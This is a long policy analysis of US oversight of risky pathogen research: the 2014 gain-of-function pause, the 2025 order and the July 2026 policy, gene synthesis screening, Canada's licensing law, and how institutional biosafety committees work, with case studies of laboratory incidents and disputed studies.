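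The new framework left out the fifth recommendation. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance on how departments should review this research, and on 19 December HHS published its own framework and NIH lifted the pause. The HHS framework, called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), covered any pathogen with pandemic potential that researchers had enhanced, not just the three viruses in the pause. But it applied only to research that HHS might fund, and no other department set up such a review.

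Collins said the change was not particularly significant. Lipsitch called it "a small step forward" but saw a loophole in the rule about safer alternatives. In *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, he told CIDRAP that a scientist could always satisfy the rule by asking whether a particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, since only the dangerous experiment can answer that with certainty. Tom Inglesby, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended.

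In the years that followed, only four projects went through the full review, according to *Research Reviews* from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness.

| Referred for review | Reviewers' decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (two bird flu projects paused in 2014) | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| 2019 | High-risk part not acceptable | The rest received funding |
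| 2024 | High-risk part not acceptable | No part received funding |

The number is hard to interpret. It may be low because few people do this work. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on NSABB, put the total at perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide. Scientists may also have avoided the review, since NIH let them remove the high-risk experiments from a proposal instead. HHS has not published how many projects researchers withdrew after referral. For comparison, NIH told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on pathogens and toxins covered by the older dual-use policy, though many of those would not have involved enhancing anything.

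In a January 2026 report, GAO criticized this lack of information. HHS agencies told the White House, but not the public, about the risks of their dual-use projects and the measures taken to reduce them. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said they did not publish such information because nothing required them to, while officials at CDC and ASPR were willing to share more. GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. The lack of disclosure weakens the argument that academia is more open, because although university scientists usually publish their results, the public has seen much less of how experiments are judged safe enough to do.

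### Did the pause delay useful work?

Many virologists say the pause damaged research well beyond the projects on NIH's list. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins told Undark that all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu went on hold, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois had a grant held up for a few months over a strain he considered low-risk. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon told NSABB that many researchers had stopped work because they were unsure whether the rules applied to them. The board's chair, Samuel Stanley, worried that the uncertainty had put young scientists off the field.

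The framework also caused delays. One scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied in February 2022 for money to study a weakened form of the COVID-19 virus. The proposal passed peer review, but NIH sent it on for the special review. It was refused in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Imperiale couldn't tell from a description whether the work was of concern, but he was sure the process had been too slow.

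Lipsitch replied that little of value had been lost. In 2017 he said that experiments with enhanced viruses had "done almost nothing" to improve pandemic preparedness, and he wanted the moratorium extended to privately funded research. He doubted that laboratory findings would predict the next outbreak, because flu viruses evolve quickly and a genetic change that matters in one strain may have a different effect in another. Kawaoka disagreed, saying that work like his H5N1 study had already shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine.

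GAO looked into this dispute but could not resolve it. It searched for literature from 2019 to 2024 and found 11 relevant items, including seven commentaries and only two research articles. It also reviewed seven policy reports and interviewed eight experts. Seven of the experts said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said it had been useful in testing a COVID-19 vaccine, while an opponent said developers respond to diseases found in nature, not to viruses made in laboratories.

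Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a benefit. Some sources counted additions to general knowledge that vaccine developers later used, while others counted only direct use. GAO also defined the research more broadly than NSABB had, so some of the benefits it recorded may have come from work that the pause did not cover. The report draws on so few sources, most of them opinion pieces, that it is better evidence that experts disagree than evidence for either side.

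Critics such as Lipsitch have a stronger case for pausing the highest-risk experiments than for the pause as a whole. Pekosz's seasonal flu work and the MERS studies in mice were not what Lipsitch was most worried about, and delaying them did harm even if he was right about everything else. A narrower definition of the research to be paused, and faster answers for researchers unsure whether it covered their work, would have avoided much of that harm.

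### Did it reduce the risk?

If the paused projects were dangerous and nobody did the same work elsewhere, the pause lowered $N$, the number of dangerous projects in the earlier formula, by up to 21 at the start and by about 11 for three years. Some researchers may also have turned to safer methods. Kawaoka said that his group had been studying, without live virus, how bird flu adapts to mammals, and that it would now propose tests on the virus itself.

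The pause did not directly lower $A$, the chance that a given project leads to a harmful accident. Other measures did more to address the failures of 2014. At NIH, Seema Lakdawala and her colleagues spent about a month checking hundreds of thousands of frozen flu samples to make sure nothing dangerous was in the wrong place, which at least dealt with the problem of the forgotten smallpox vials.

The pause shows that a government can quickly stop academic research it pays for, without passing a law or waiting for scientists to agree. The US government did this again in 2025, when an executive order suspended funding for this kind of research. It has this power because it funds the work, not because the work happens at a university, and a company under a federal contract would have had to stop too. Being able to stop a laboratory's research quickly also doesn't make the laboratory safe while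 it is running.

Measuring any effect on accidents would have required figures from before, during and after the pause. In 2016 NSABB advised the government to consider collecting data on laboratory incidents, including near misses. Nearly nine years later, the Congressional Research Service found that reporting requirements still varied between institutions and that nobody gathered all the reports in one place.

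## Which rules bind a university laboratory and which bind a company?

Much American oversight of dangerous pathogens still works through funding conditions rather than law, as the 2014 pause did. Two laboratories doing the same experiment can therefore face very different rules, depending more on who funds them than on whether they are academic or commercial.

### Laws that bind everyone

Select agent law, which Congress passed in the 1990s and 2000s, is the clearest example of a rule that binds both universities and companies. Anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin must register with the government, put staff through federal security checks and accept inspections.

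Gerald Epstein, who helped design the 2017 review framework, explained in a 2024 interview why it matters that unauthorized possession is a crime. If he suspected a neighbor of keeping a barrel of anthrax in the basement, he could call the police and they would have grounds to investigate. He wanted there to be similar grounds to investigate companies that experiment on pandemic pathogens without oversight. "Right now, there's no law they are breaking," he said in Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic*. That is slightly too strong, since a company working on a listed pathogen must obey select agent law, but a company that enhanced an unlisted virus could fall outside that law.

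US export controls cover biological materials and some technical information, whoever sends them abroad. The controls generally exempt the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. University laboratories routinely rely on this exemption, but a company that keeps its results secret cannot.

Workplace safety law is also somewhat stricter on companies. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires private employers to protect staff from recognized serious hazards, but it does not cover state government employees, including many people at public universities. Many states cover these employees under their own plans. The law is meant to protect workers, however, and a pandemic would mostly harm other people.

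These laws alone regulate companies at least as much as universities. The extra control over universities comes from their funders.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

Compliance with NIH's biosafety guidelines is a "term and condition of award," according to NIH (2026), and would remain so under a draft replacement. The rules on dual-use research are also tied to funding. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined and widened the older reviews of dual-use work and enhanced pathogens, but like its predecessors, it applied only to federally funded research. COGR, an association of research institutions, warned that the policy "vastly expands" the range of agents and experiments needing review.

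President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, rescinding the policy the day before it was due to take effect. The order cut off federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest until a new policy was ready. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later, according to its *Implementation Update*. In June it began terminating and suspending existing projects, including collaborations it did not fund, as the University of Maine told its researchers.

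The order also called for a separate strategy on research without federal funding, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. Earlier policies had not regulated such research.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines with two tests. An experiment must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences." In general terms, the outcomes are:

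- a more harmful agent
- weaker immunity or less effective vaccines
- resistance to treatment, or evasion of detection
- easier spread or longer survival
- a change in which hosts the agent infects
- hosts that are more susceptible
- the return of an eradicated or extinct agent

The Alberta horsepox project seems to fit the last description, but the ban would still not have stopped it, because Tonix paid for the work.

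Research that might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive federal money if reviewers are satisfied that it will stay within the limits. The lead scientist first decides whether a proposal might lead to such an outcome and attests to the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist and an institutional review entity, a panel of at least five experts without conflicts of interest, analyze the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the work, the scientist and the panel also write a plan for reducing the risks. A single government-wide review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides whether to fund the work.

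This would have closed part of the gap that the H5N1 studies exposed. Scientists now have to consider the danger of the information itself before they apply, and people outside the laboratory examine the proposal before the work starts. But scientists still make the first judgment about their own projects. To check those judgments, the review body may audit each year up to a quarter of the proposals whose applicants reported no concern.

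The policy calls the review body "independent" and "third-party," although the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. Members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must report publicly on its recommendations every year. Susan Ehrlich, who had wanted to limit the funders' role after the H5N1 dispute, might have considered this only a partial success.

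An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Each award must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue over a false statement under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

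Much of this is not yet in operation. The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November 2026, although another passage allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The review body was due within 90 days. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes whose latest entry is from 16 November, still told researchers to watch for the guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects NIH has flagged stay suspended until both the guidance and the review body exist.

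### Three laboratories

The U.S. government defined "research institution" to include corporations, partnerships and sole proprietors, so a company that takes federal money for life-science research has the same duties as a university.

| Rule | University with federal grants | Company with a federal life-science contract | Company with no public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent law | Binding | Binding | Binding |
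| Export controls | Binding, with an exemption for most published research | Binding, and secret work gets no such exemption | Binding, and secret work gets no such exemption |
| Workplace safety law | Binding on private universities; depends on the state for public ones | Binding | Binding |
| NIH biosafety guidelines | Binding if NIH supports the institution | Binding if NIH supports the company | Voluntary |
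| July 2026 policy | Binding | Binding | Encouraged |

The policy requires a university with federal grants to check all its life-science research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and to report any privately funded work that meets them to its main federal funder each year. The ban covers only federal money. Read literally, the policy would let a donor pay for an experiment at a university that federal money can't fund, though the university would have to report it. The policy encourages universities to have procedures for stopping such work but doesn't require them. Few universities would probably want to risk annoying an agency, given how much they depend on its grants.

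A company with a federal contract for life-science research has the same duty to report, so even a small contract can bring the rest of its pathogen research to the government's attention. A company that only sells the government software would not have this duty. The definition also refers to each "legal entity," so it is unclear whether a company could avoid reporting its private research by putting it in a different subsidiary from its federal contract, though the guidance may settle that.

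The same penalty would also affect the two institutions differently. A medical school excluded from federal life-science funding for five years might have to close laboratories and dismiss staff. A large drug company could lose one contract with little effect on its business, and it could decline later contracts if the rules became too burdensome.

The company with no public money has to obey the laws in the table but is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt the policy's oversight. Not doing so may count against it if it later applies for federal money, so a start-up hoping for a defense contract has some reason to comply, while a company that never expects to apply has much less. The government acknowledged the problem in a footnote, saying that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research by American entities. By then, the strategy that the 2025 order had called for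 had become the job of a working group, which would "explore" regulation and legislation.

Congress had not passed such a law when the government wrote the footnote. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board to review high-risk experiments, but it too concerns government-funded research.

### Scientists' objections and the government's answer

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines its prohibited categories too broadly and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safe facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease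 research in general.

According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), Marc Lipsitch said officials could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive." His criticism carries particular weight because he has argued for tighter control of these experiments for over a decade.

The text supports him. The policy's "societal consequences" include trade losses for a farm commodity as well as a surge in hospital admissions. Scientists must consider "epistemic" risks, a term the policy does not define. The opening says some research should never be done, but a footnote to the prohibited category says possible medical benefits should be weighed against the harm. A scientist could reasonably read this as an absolute ban or as a balancing test. Since failing to recognize prohibited work can lead to the five-year penalty, cautious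 universities are likely to choose the stricter reading, much as some laboratories stopped harmless work during the 2014 pause.

Biosafety staff had made similar complaints about the 2024 policy. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analyzed a two-day workshop held in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists. Participants found the text repetitive and hard to interpret, and one said that the people who had to carry it out "literally don't know how to apply this." They feared that two institutions would read the same rule in opposite ways. The vagueness therefore predates the current administration, and may be hard to avoid in a policy meant to cover experiments nobody has thought of yet.

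That difficulty is also the best argument for the new approach. Older policies relied largely on lists of agents, which are clear but miss any danger that is not on the list. The 2026 policy is based instead on what an experiment might cause. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defending it on the grounds that some research is too risky to pursue, that the whole biomedical enterprise must assess its risks, and that researchers and funders must be accountable for doing so. The policy also states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products. A virologist still can't tell from this whether a particular experiment is allowed. The guidance will have to make that clear, ideally with worked examples, which the workshop participants had asked for in 2024.

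### The same gap in DNA orders

Suppliers of made-to-order synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organizations began working on safeguards after scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and that by the mid-2000s they had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. In 2024 the government made federal life-science funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen.

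On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter one. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers and report suspicious orders. Eight days later NIH issued guidance that set deadlines of 13 July 2027 for DNA and RNA and 11 October 2027 for the machines.

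The rule still depends on who is buying. A university laboratory with a federal grant has to buy synthetic DNA from a certified supplier, but a privately funded company can buy from anyone. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but those that serve only private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. The biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt hopes the policy will nudge suppliers toward screening all customers, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*.

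A company may welcome a rule that its competitors also have to follow. DNA suppliers that screen orders, for example, have a commercial reason to want a law requiring it, since they now compete with firms that save money by not screening. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

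Congress has bills on gene synthesis screening but had passed none of them as of mid-November. One from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and sent to committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI wants members to combine the proposals and pass them early in the next Congress. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argued that making screening a condition of selling in the American market could also spread it abroad, because foreign suppliers would want to keep their American customers.

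Rules on DNA orders are easier to extend to companies than rules on experiments. There are fairly few suppliers, and they already handle every order, so the government can regulate them without knowing about each laboratory. But a company that experiments on a virus it already holds may not use an outside supplier.

### Do strict funding rules push research into companies?

Several participants in the 2024 workshop feared that scientists would move risky projects to places with weaker rules, in the United States or abroad. Gregory Koblentz had the same worry after the horsepox project.

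Displacement does not have to be complete to matter, but it has to be fairly large, or the new location much riskier, to cancel the benefit of a ban. Suppose a ban ends a number of equally risky university projects, a share $d$ of them resumes elsewhere, and each of those becomes $k$ times as risky as before. Total risk rises only if

$$d \times k > 1$$

The projects that move have to become more than five times as risky if one in five moves, but only more than twice as risky if half do.

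Nobody has good figures for either number. Epstein told Undark that he was not sure whether companies do this kind of research at all. Michael Callahan said in 2016 that commercial gain-of-function work was under way around the world, but he may have been using a broader definition. Even the publicly funded work is poorly documented. Epstein mentioned a survey in which 10 to 20 percent of biosafety officers said their institutions did research that would need the special federal review, yet only four projects had gone through it in seven years. He could not tell whether the officers had misunderstood the definition or laboratories were skipping the review.

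Two considerations suggest that $d$ is small in the United States. A company needs some prospect of a product, and an experiment that shows how a virus might evolve rarely offers one. Privately funded research at the same university must still be reported, so a professor who wanted to avoid federal scrutiny entirely would have to move to an employer with no federal life-science money, and would probably lose laboratory space and students as well.

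Moving between countries may be easier. Ron Fouchier turned to European funding during the American dispute, but his new funder was public and his laboratory in Rotterdam remained under Dutch and European rules. His case is weak evidence that researchers leave for unregulated companies.

Even if displacement is common, it is a better reason to cover companies than to relax the rules on universities. Epstein thought only legislation could govern research without federal money, but he said governments have been reluctant to legislate because Congress lacks the technical expertise and a badly drafted law is hard to correct without passing another. Select agent law partly avoids this problem because Congress set the basic duties and left the list of agents to government departments, which can revise it. Epstein also suggested that liability insurers might examine this research more closely. Their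 scrutiny could reach companies sooner than a new law would, but only companies that buy insurance.

### Canada licenses the laboratory

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, applies to universities, hospitals and companies, regardless of who funds the work. A laboratory generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada to work with pathogens that cause human disease. The Act covers far more than American select agent law, which is limited to a short list of especially dangerous agents. People who handle the most sensitive agents need a security clearance. Laboratories must also report certain accidents to the agency, so Canada has national figures on them that the United States lacks.

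Canada's pathogen law applies to companies that take no public money and to professors with private sponsors. But it requires a licence to work with pathogens, not a national review of each risky experiment. The Alberta team recreated horsepox after the law had taken full effect, and Koblentz found that Canada's oversight of dual-use research had not covered the project. A similar American law would cover privately funded work, but Congress would still have to decide which experiments need outside approval before they begin.

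## How well do institutional biosafety committees work?

Canada licenses laboratories, but the United States mostly leaves safety decisions to institutions, except for work with select agents. At nearly every American research university, and at many companies, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) judges whether a proposed experiment is safe enough and what precautions it needs. The case for academia relies heavily on how well these committees do this review.

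### Origins in the 1970s

In 1974 a panel of scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford warned that organisms made with recombinant DNA methods might be hazardous. Berg chaired the Asilomar conference the next year, and in 1976 NIH issued guidelines based on its outline. Since then, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), scientists at any institution with NIH funding have generally needed a biosafety committee's approval before altering an organism's DNA.

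Scientists who ignore the NIH guidelines commit no crime, though NIH can demand changes or withdraw funding. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed giving an independent commission power over genetic engineering, and the major scientific organizations rallied to defeat his bill. When Harvard wanted to build a new laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, city councilman David Clem objected in 1976 that NIH had "a vested interest" in the research it would be regulating. Cambridge passed its own biosafety rules, but few other cities did.

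### Members and procedure

NIH requires each committee to have at least five members, including two who represent the surrounding community and have no other connection to the institution. Institutions with BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories must also appoint a biological safety officer.

A scientist who wants to start a project first assesses the risks, proposes a containment level and submits a protocol. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, told Undark that protocols ran to 50 or 100 pages. He assigned each one to members with relevant expertise, or to someone at another university if nobody at his own knew the organism. The committee then met to discuss the scientist's experience, the staff's training and the laboratory. A committee can require stricter containment than the scientist proposed, but under the current guidelines it needs NIH's approval to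 allow anything weaker.

Committee work takes time. Boston University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) September 20, 2022 Meeting Minutes* (2023) record a video and phone meeting that lasted two hours and 45 minutes, with 15 members present for all or part of it. Committees mostly consider how to do an experiment safely, not whether anyone should do it. In the earlier formula, they can lower $A$, the chance of a harmful accident, but they affect $N$ and $P$ much less.

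### Companies and committees for hire

Some companies need a biosafety committee because they take NIH money, and others because of their location. Boston and Cambridge require anyone doing recombinant DNA research to have one, regardless of who funds the work. Many clinics and biotechnology companies also need a committee's approval to test gene therapies or mRNA vaccines in people. Other companies set one up voluntarily, presumably to reassure partners and neighbors.

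Many institutions hire an outside firm to run their biosafety committees. By early 2022, three firms ran more than 1,000 committees. One, Clinical Biosafety Services, charged about $6,000 a year and paid members about $150 a meeting. Its larger rival, Advarra, put the same core experts on hundreds of committees, added local representatives from a national network, and aimed to review proposals within six business days.

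David Gillum, then chief safety officer at Arizona State University, wondered whether committees run by commercial firms represent the institution or the community. Firms had asked him to serve as a community member even though he was a prominent biosafety expert. A firm that often rejects projects could also lose clients. Advarra's Daniel Eisenman answered that pay does not depend on the decision and that rubber-stamping would ruin the firm's reputation. Hired reviewers have one advantage over professors because they don't share a department with the person whose project they turn down. But a client can change firms more easily than a university can replace its faculty.

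### The first large survey

In May 1987, GAO sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH. Of the 261 who replied, 205 were from the public sector and 56 were from private companies. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) compared the two groups' answers.

| Practice or opinion | Public sector | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Committee had adopted emergency plans | 41% | 73% |
| Health monitoring program for staff | 30% | 66% |
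| Stricter research rules than NIH required | 20% | 50% |
| Encouraged open meetings | 9% | 0% |
| Chair thought research needing review was at least somewhat likely to escape notice | 35% | 26% |

The companies did better on every safety measure here and worse on openness, although hardly any public institution encouraged open meetings either. But the sample favored the companies. Registering a committee was voluntary for them, and GAO estimated that only about half of those doing such research had done it. The careless ones probably hadn't. Universities with NIH grants had to register. The answers also describe procedures, so they don't show which sector had fewer accidents.

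GAO also described a case at Montana State University in which a researcher bypassed the committee. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, who held the university's only endowed research chair, put genetically engineered bacteria into 14 elm trees on campus to test a treatment for Dutch elm disease. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told him that he needed its approval first. He asked the committee for a review only after the experiment had begun. The committee's chairman had earlier written to every department asking about such projects, but Strobel had not replied.

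Strobel called his action "civil disobedience" and later admitted it was wrong. The university's president reprimanded him, and EPA told him to get committee review and a cosponsor for future applications. The committee decided that NIH's guidelines probably did not cover the bacteria, though EPA's rules did. Although the risk was low, the mild sanctions disappointed the chairman, who feared researchers would now decide for themselves which experiments needed review.

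### Asking for the minutes

NIH requires committees to give their minutes to anyone who asks. In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, asked 390 of them for minutes. He asked Tulane University, which was building three new BSL-3 laboratories, for the minutes of only the last two meetings, according to a newspaper article reposted in GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005).

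Many universities refused, and others struggled to find any records. Hammond recalled that Utah State, then a center of research on biological weapons agents, had no record that its committee had ever met. He was a campaigner, and he told Undark this many years later, but other evidence supports him. Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of those that replied did not train their members, or approved research without the full committee, which broke NIH's rules. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for making sure that experiments reached the committee.

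NIH sometimes stepped in. After Adelman joined Virginia Tech's committee in 2007, NIH found that the committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Scientists there had been used to "rubber-stamping," he said, and it took them time to adapt. The experience convinced him that a committee can work if it has a dedicated chair and the university's support. But NIH doesn't audit committees to find the bad ones. Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, said audits were not "really our role as a funder."

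Undark repeated Hammond's test in October 2021 with eight institutions in the New York area. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually did and invited a reporter to a meeting, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. The three meetings Undark observed were better than these slow responses suggest. At Columbia University, for example, a community member questioned whether a laboratory's procedures were good enough to keep two dangerous coronaviruses apart. This suggests that a committee can be secretive and still do its job, but outsiders can't tell whether it does without access.

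Universities have some good reasons to be cautious about releasing committee minutes. Minutes can reveal where a laboratory keeps dangerous material, and some virologists have received threats. NIH lets institutions redact such details. In March 2025 it told institutions to post their minutes online, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* applies this rule to meetings held from 1 June 2025.

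### Two accidents in Wisconsin

In late 2013, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which had done one of the disputed H5N1 studies, had two accidents a week apart. The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols* reconstructed them from the university's correspondence with NIH. In the first, a researcher dropped a dish and splashed modified H5N1 virus onto his protective suit, which left his ankles bare. In the second, a researcher pricked his finger with a needle during a task for which the laboratory's rules did not allow needles. Both accidents carried a low risk of infection.

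The university reported both to NIH, as the guidelines require. After the needle prick, staff gave the researcher an antiviral drug, arranged for his family to move to a hotel, and drove him home to quarantine for a week. A biosafety officer called this "an exceptional response" when speaking to NIH.

NIH disagreed. It learned that the university planned to quarantine all exposed researchers at home, even those at high risk of infection. NIH's guidelines allowed home quarantine after low-risk accidents like these two but required a dedicated facility, such as a hospital, after more serious ones. Earlier that year, Kawaoka had told NIH that he had a quarantine apartment available. NIH threatened to suspend or end his grant, and the university changed its plan.

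The university said at the time that it had consulted doctors and state health officials. Rebecca Moritz, who worked in its biosafety office, recalled that they had worried about endangering hospital staff and occupying an isolation bed. She thought NIH had overreacted because of the controversy over Kawaoka's work. Tucker denied this. Andrea Ladd, the university's director of biological safety, told The Intercept that no incident at the laboratory had ever put the public at risk and that the two viruses were not known to spread between mammals. She attributed Kawaoka's statement about the apartment to a misunderstanding. The university now sends researchers with high-risk exposures to an isolation room at a local hospital.

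The university pointed out that select agent inspectors had visited recently and had not objected to the workers' bare ankles. When NIH asked the select agent program, its staff agreed with NIH that bare skin was unacceptable. A local committee can't be expected to settle every such question alone if two federal programs could leave a leading laboratory unsure whether its workers should cover their ankles.

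Reporting worked in the sense that NIH found out quickly and got the quarantine plan changed. But the university had already adopted the plan, which came to NIH's attention only after two accidents. The public learned of the needle prick 18 months later and of the spill only in 2021. The Intercept reviewed more than 5,500 pages of incident reports spanning 18 years and found no other case in which NIH had threatened to withhold funding. Officials answered many reports with a short thank-you email.

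The university later showed laboratory staff a training slide that read "Cannot have more accidents" and also "MUST report any incidents, even the most minor." Staff who took the first instruction seriously had a reason not to report incidents.

### Boston University's coronavirus study

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study of why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease. They had combined part of omicron with the original strain. The combined virus killed 80% of infected mice, while omicron killed none and the original strain killed all, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022). The *Daily Mail* reported that the university had made a deadly new COVID strain.

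The university's committee and the Boston Public Health Commission, a city agency, had both approved the experiments. Offord reported in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that NIAID had not known the work involved a combined virus. NIH said that it had neither reviewed nor funded the experiments and was examining whether its rules applied, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research*. NIH does not seem to have published a conclusion.

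*NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), in Boston University's own research magazine, The Brink, gave two reasons why the university had no duty to tell NIAID about the experiments. The first was that the university had paid for them itself. But the researchers' paper credited five NIH grants, and NIH asked for an explanation. *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request*, also in The Brink, reported the university's answer that two grants for shared equipment were cited correctly and the other three by mistake. For example, one scientist had used general support from an NIH-funded program to engineer human cells for other laboratories, then used some of the cells in the omicron study. Boston University (2022) argued that this did not make the study part of the award. The distinction may be correct, but a university that wants to avoid federal review could easily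 abuse it.

The second reason was that there had been no gain of function, because the new virus was less deadly to mice than the original strain. That is true, but the new virus was also far deadlier than omicron. The same problem of what to compare a new virus with had come up in Gryphon's risk study. The Boston team's director admitted that it was "a murky world."

The committee did what NIH asks of it, and a second body with no stake in the project agreed with it. The dispute was over whether the federal government should also have reviewed the study, a question the university had decided for itself. Gillum and Vogel saw this as a general weakness, because each institution interprets federal policy in its own way and there is no standard procedure for internal review. They added that biosafety jobs are often badly paid and hard to fill. The July 2026 policy's requirement to report privately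 funded work would now cover such a study if it met the policy's definition.

Alina Chan, a scientist who lives in Boston, asked on CBS News whether a small group should be able to approve the riskiest experiments in a big city without telling the public in advance. Boston University was unusually open and posted its committee's minutes years before NIH required it, but the public could read them only after the committee had made its decisions.

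### What biosafety staff said in 2024

A survey of American biosafety staff in March and April 2024 allows a more recent comparison between sectors. The researchers contacted 1,096 people through a professional association and NIH's list of committee contacts, and 541 answered at least some of the questions. They excluded 21 who worked abroad, leaving 520 responses, including 257 from public institutions, 111 from private nonprofits and 74 from for-profit companies.

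| Respondents who said their workplace... | Public | Private nonprofit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| did dual-use research of concern | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| reviewed experiments that the federal dual-use policy did not cover | 46% | 52% | 27% |
| did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens | 21% | 18% | 18% |

The differences in the last row are too small to mean anything. Universities, many of which are public or nonprofit, seem to do better in the second row. But the for-profit figure comes from only 12 of 44 people, and a company that does little dual-use research may have few borderline experiments to review. Only 20% of people who were the sole biosafety specialist at their institution reported these extra reviews, compared with 56% in teams of five or more. The researchers tested sector and team size separately, so some of the gap between sectors may reflect staffing.

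The survey is also relevant to Gerald Epstein's doubt about whether companies do pandemic pathogen research at all. The researchers wrote that 23 of the respondents who reported such research worked for private companies, but by their own percentages, about 15 of the 23 worked at nonprofits and about eight at for-profit companies. Those eight may have understood the definition of such research differently than the government does.

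These findings are all self-reported. Respondents in commercial organizations rated their workplace's system for reporting violations 3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.05 in government. The lower score may mean that company systems are worse or that company staff are more candid. About half of the people contacted did not reply. The mailing list would also have missed the companies about which least is known, those with no registered committee and no staff in the professional association.

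### Judging your own institution's work

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, served on his university's committee for 20 years and thinks it works well, but he told Undark that the system has an "inherent, built-in conflict of interest." The institution that would do the experiment also decides whether it is safe enough. A university gains grants and prestige from the projects its committee approves, and most of the members work there. When Adelman chaired Virginia Tech's committee, he had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short while he needed senior colleagues to approve his tenure. Companies have much the same conflict, with investors and product deadlines in place of grants and tenure. NIH also has a conflict because it funds the research it oversees.

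The usual defense is that local reviewers know things a national panel can't learn from a file. They can visit the laboratory, and they know whether its staff have done this kind of work before. The biosafety consultant Barbara Johnson also argued that institutions have every reason to avoid a weak committee because one can cause them trouble. Her argument is convincing for ordinary accidents, which mostly harm an institution's own staff and reputation, but less convincing for a pandemic, because nearly all of the harm would fall on other people.

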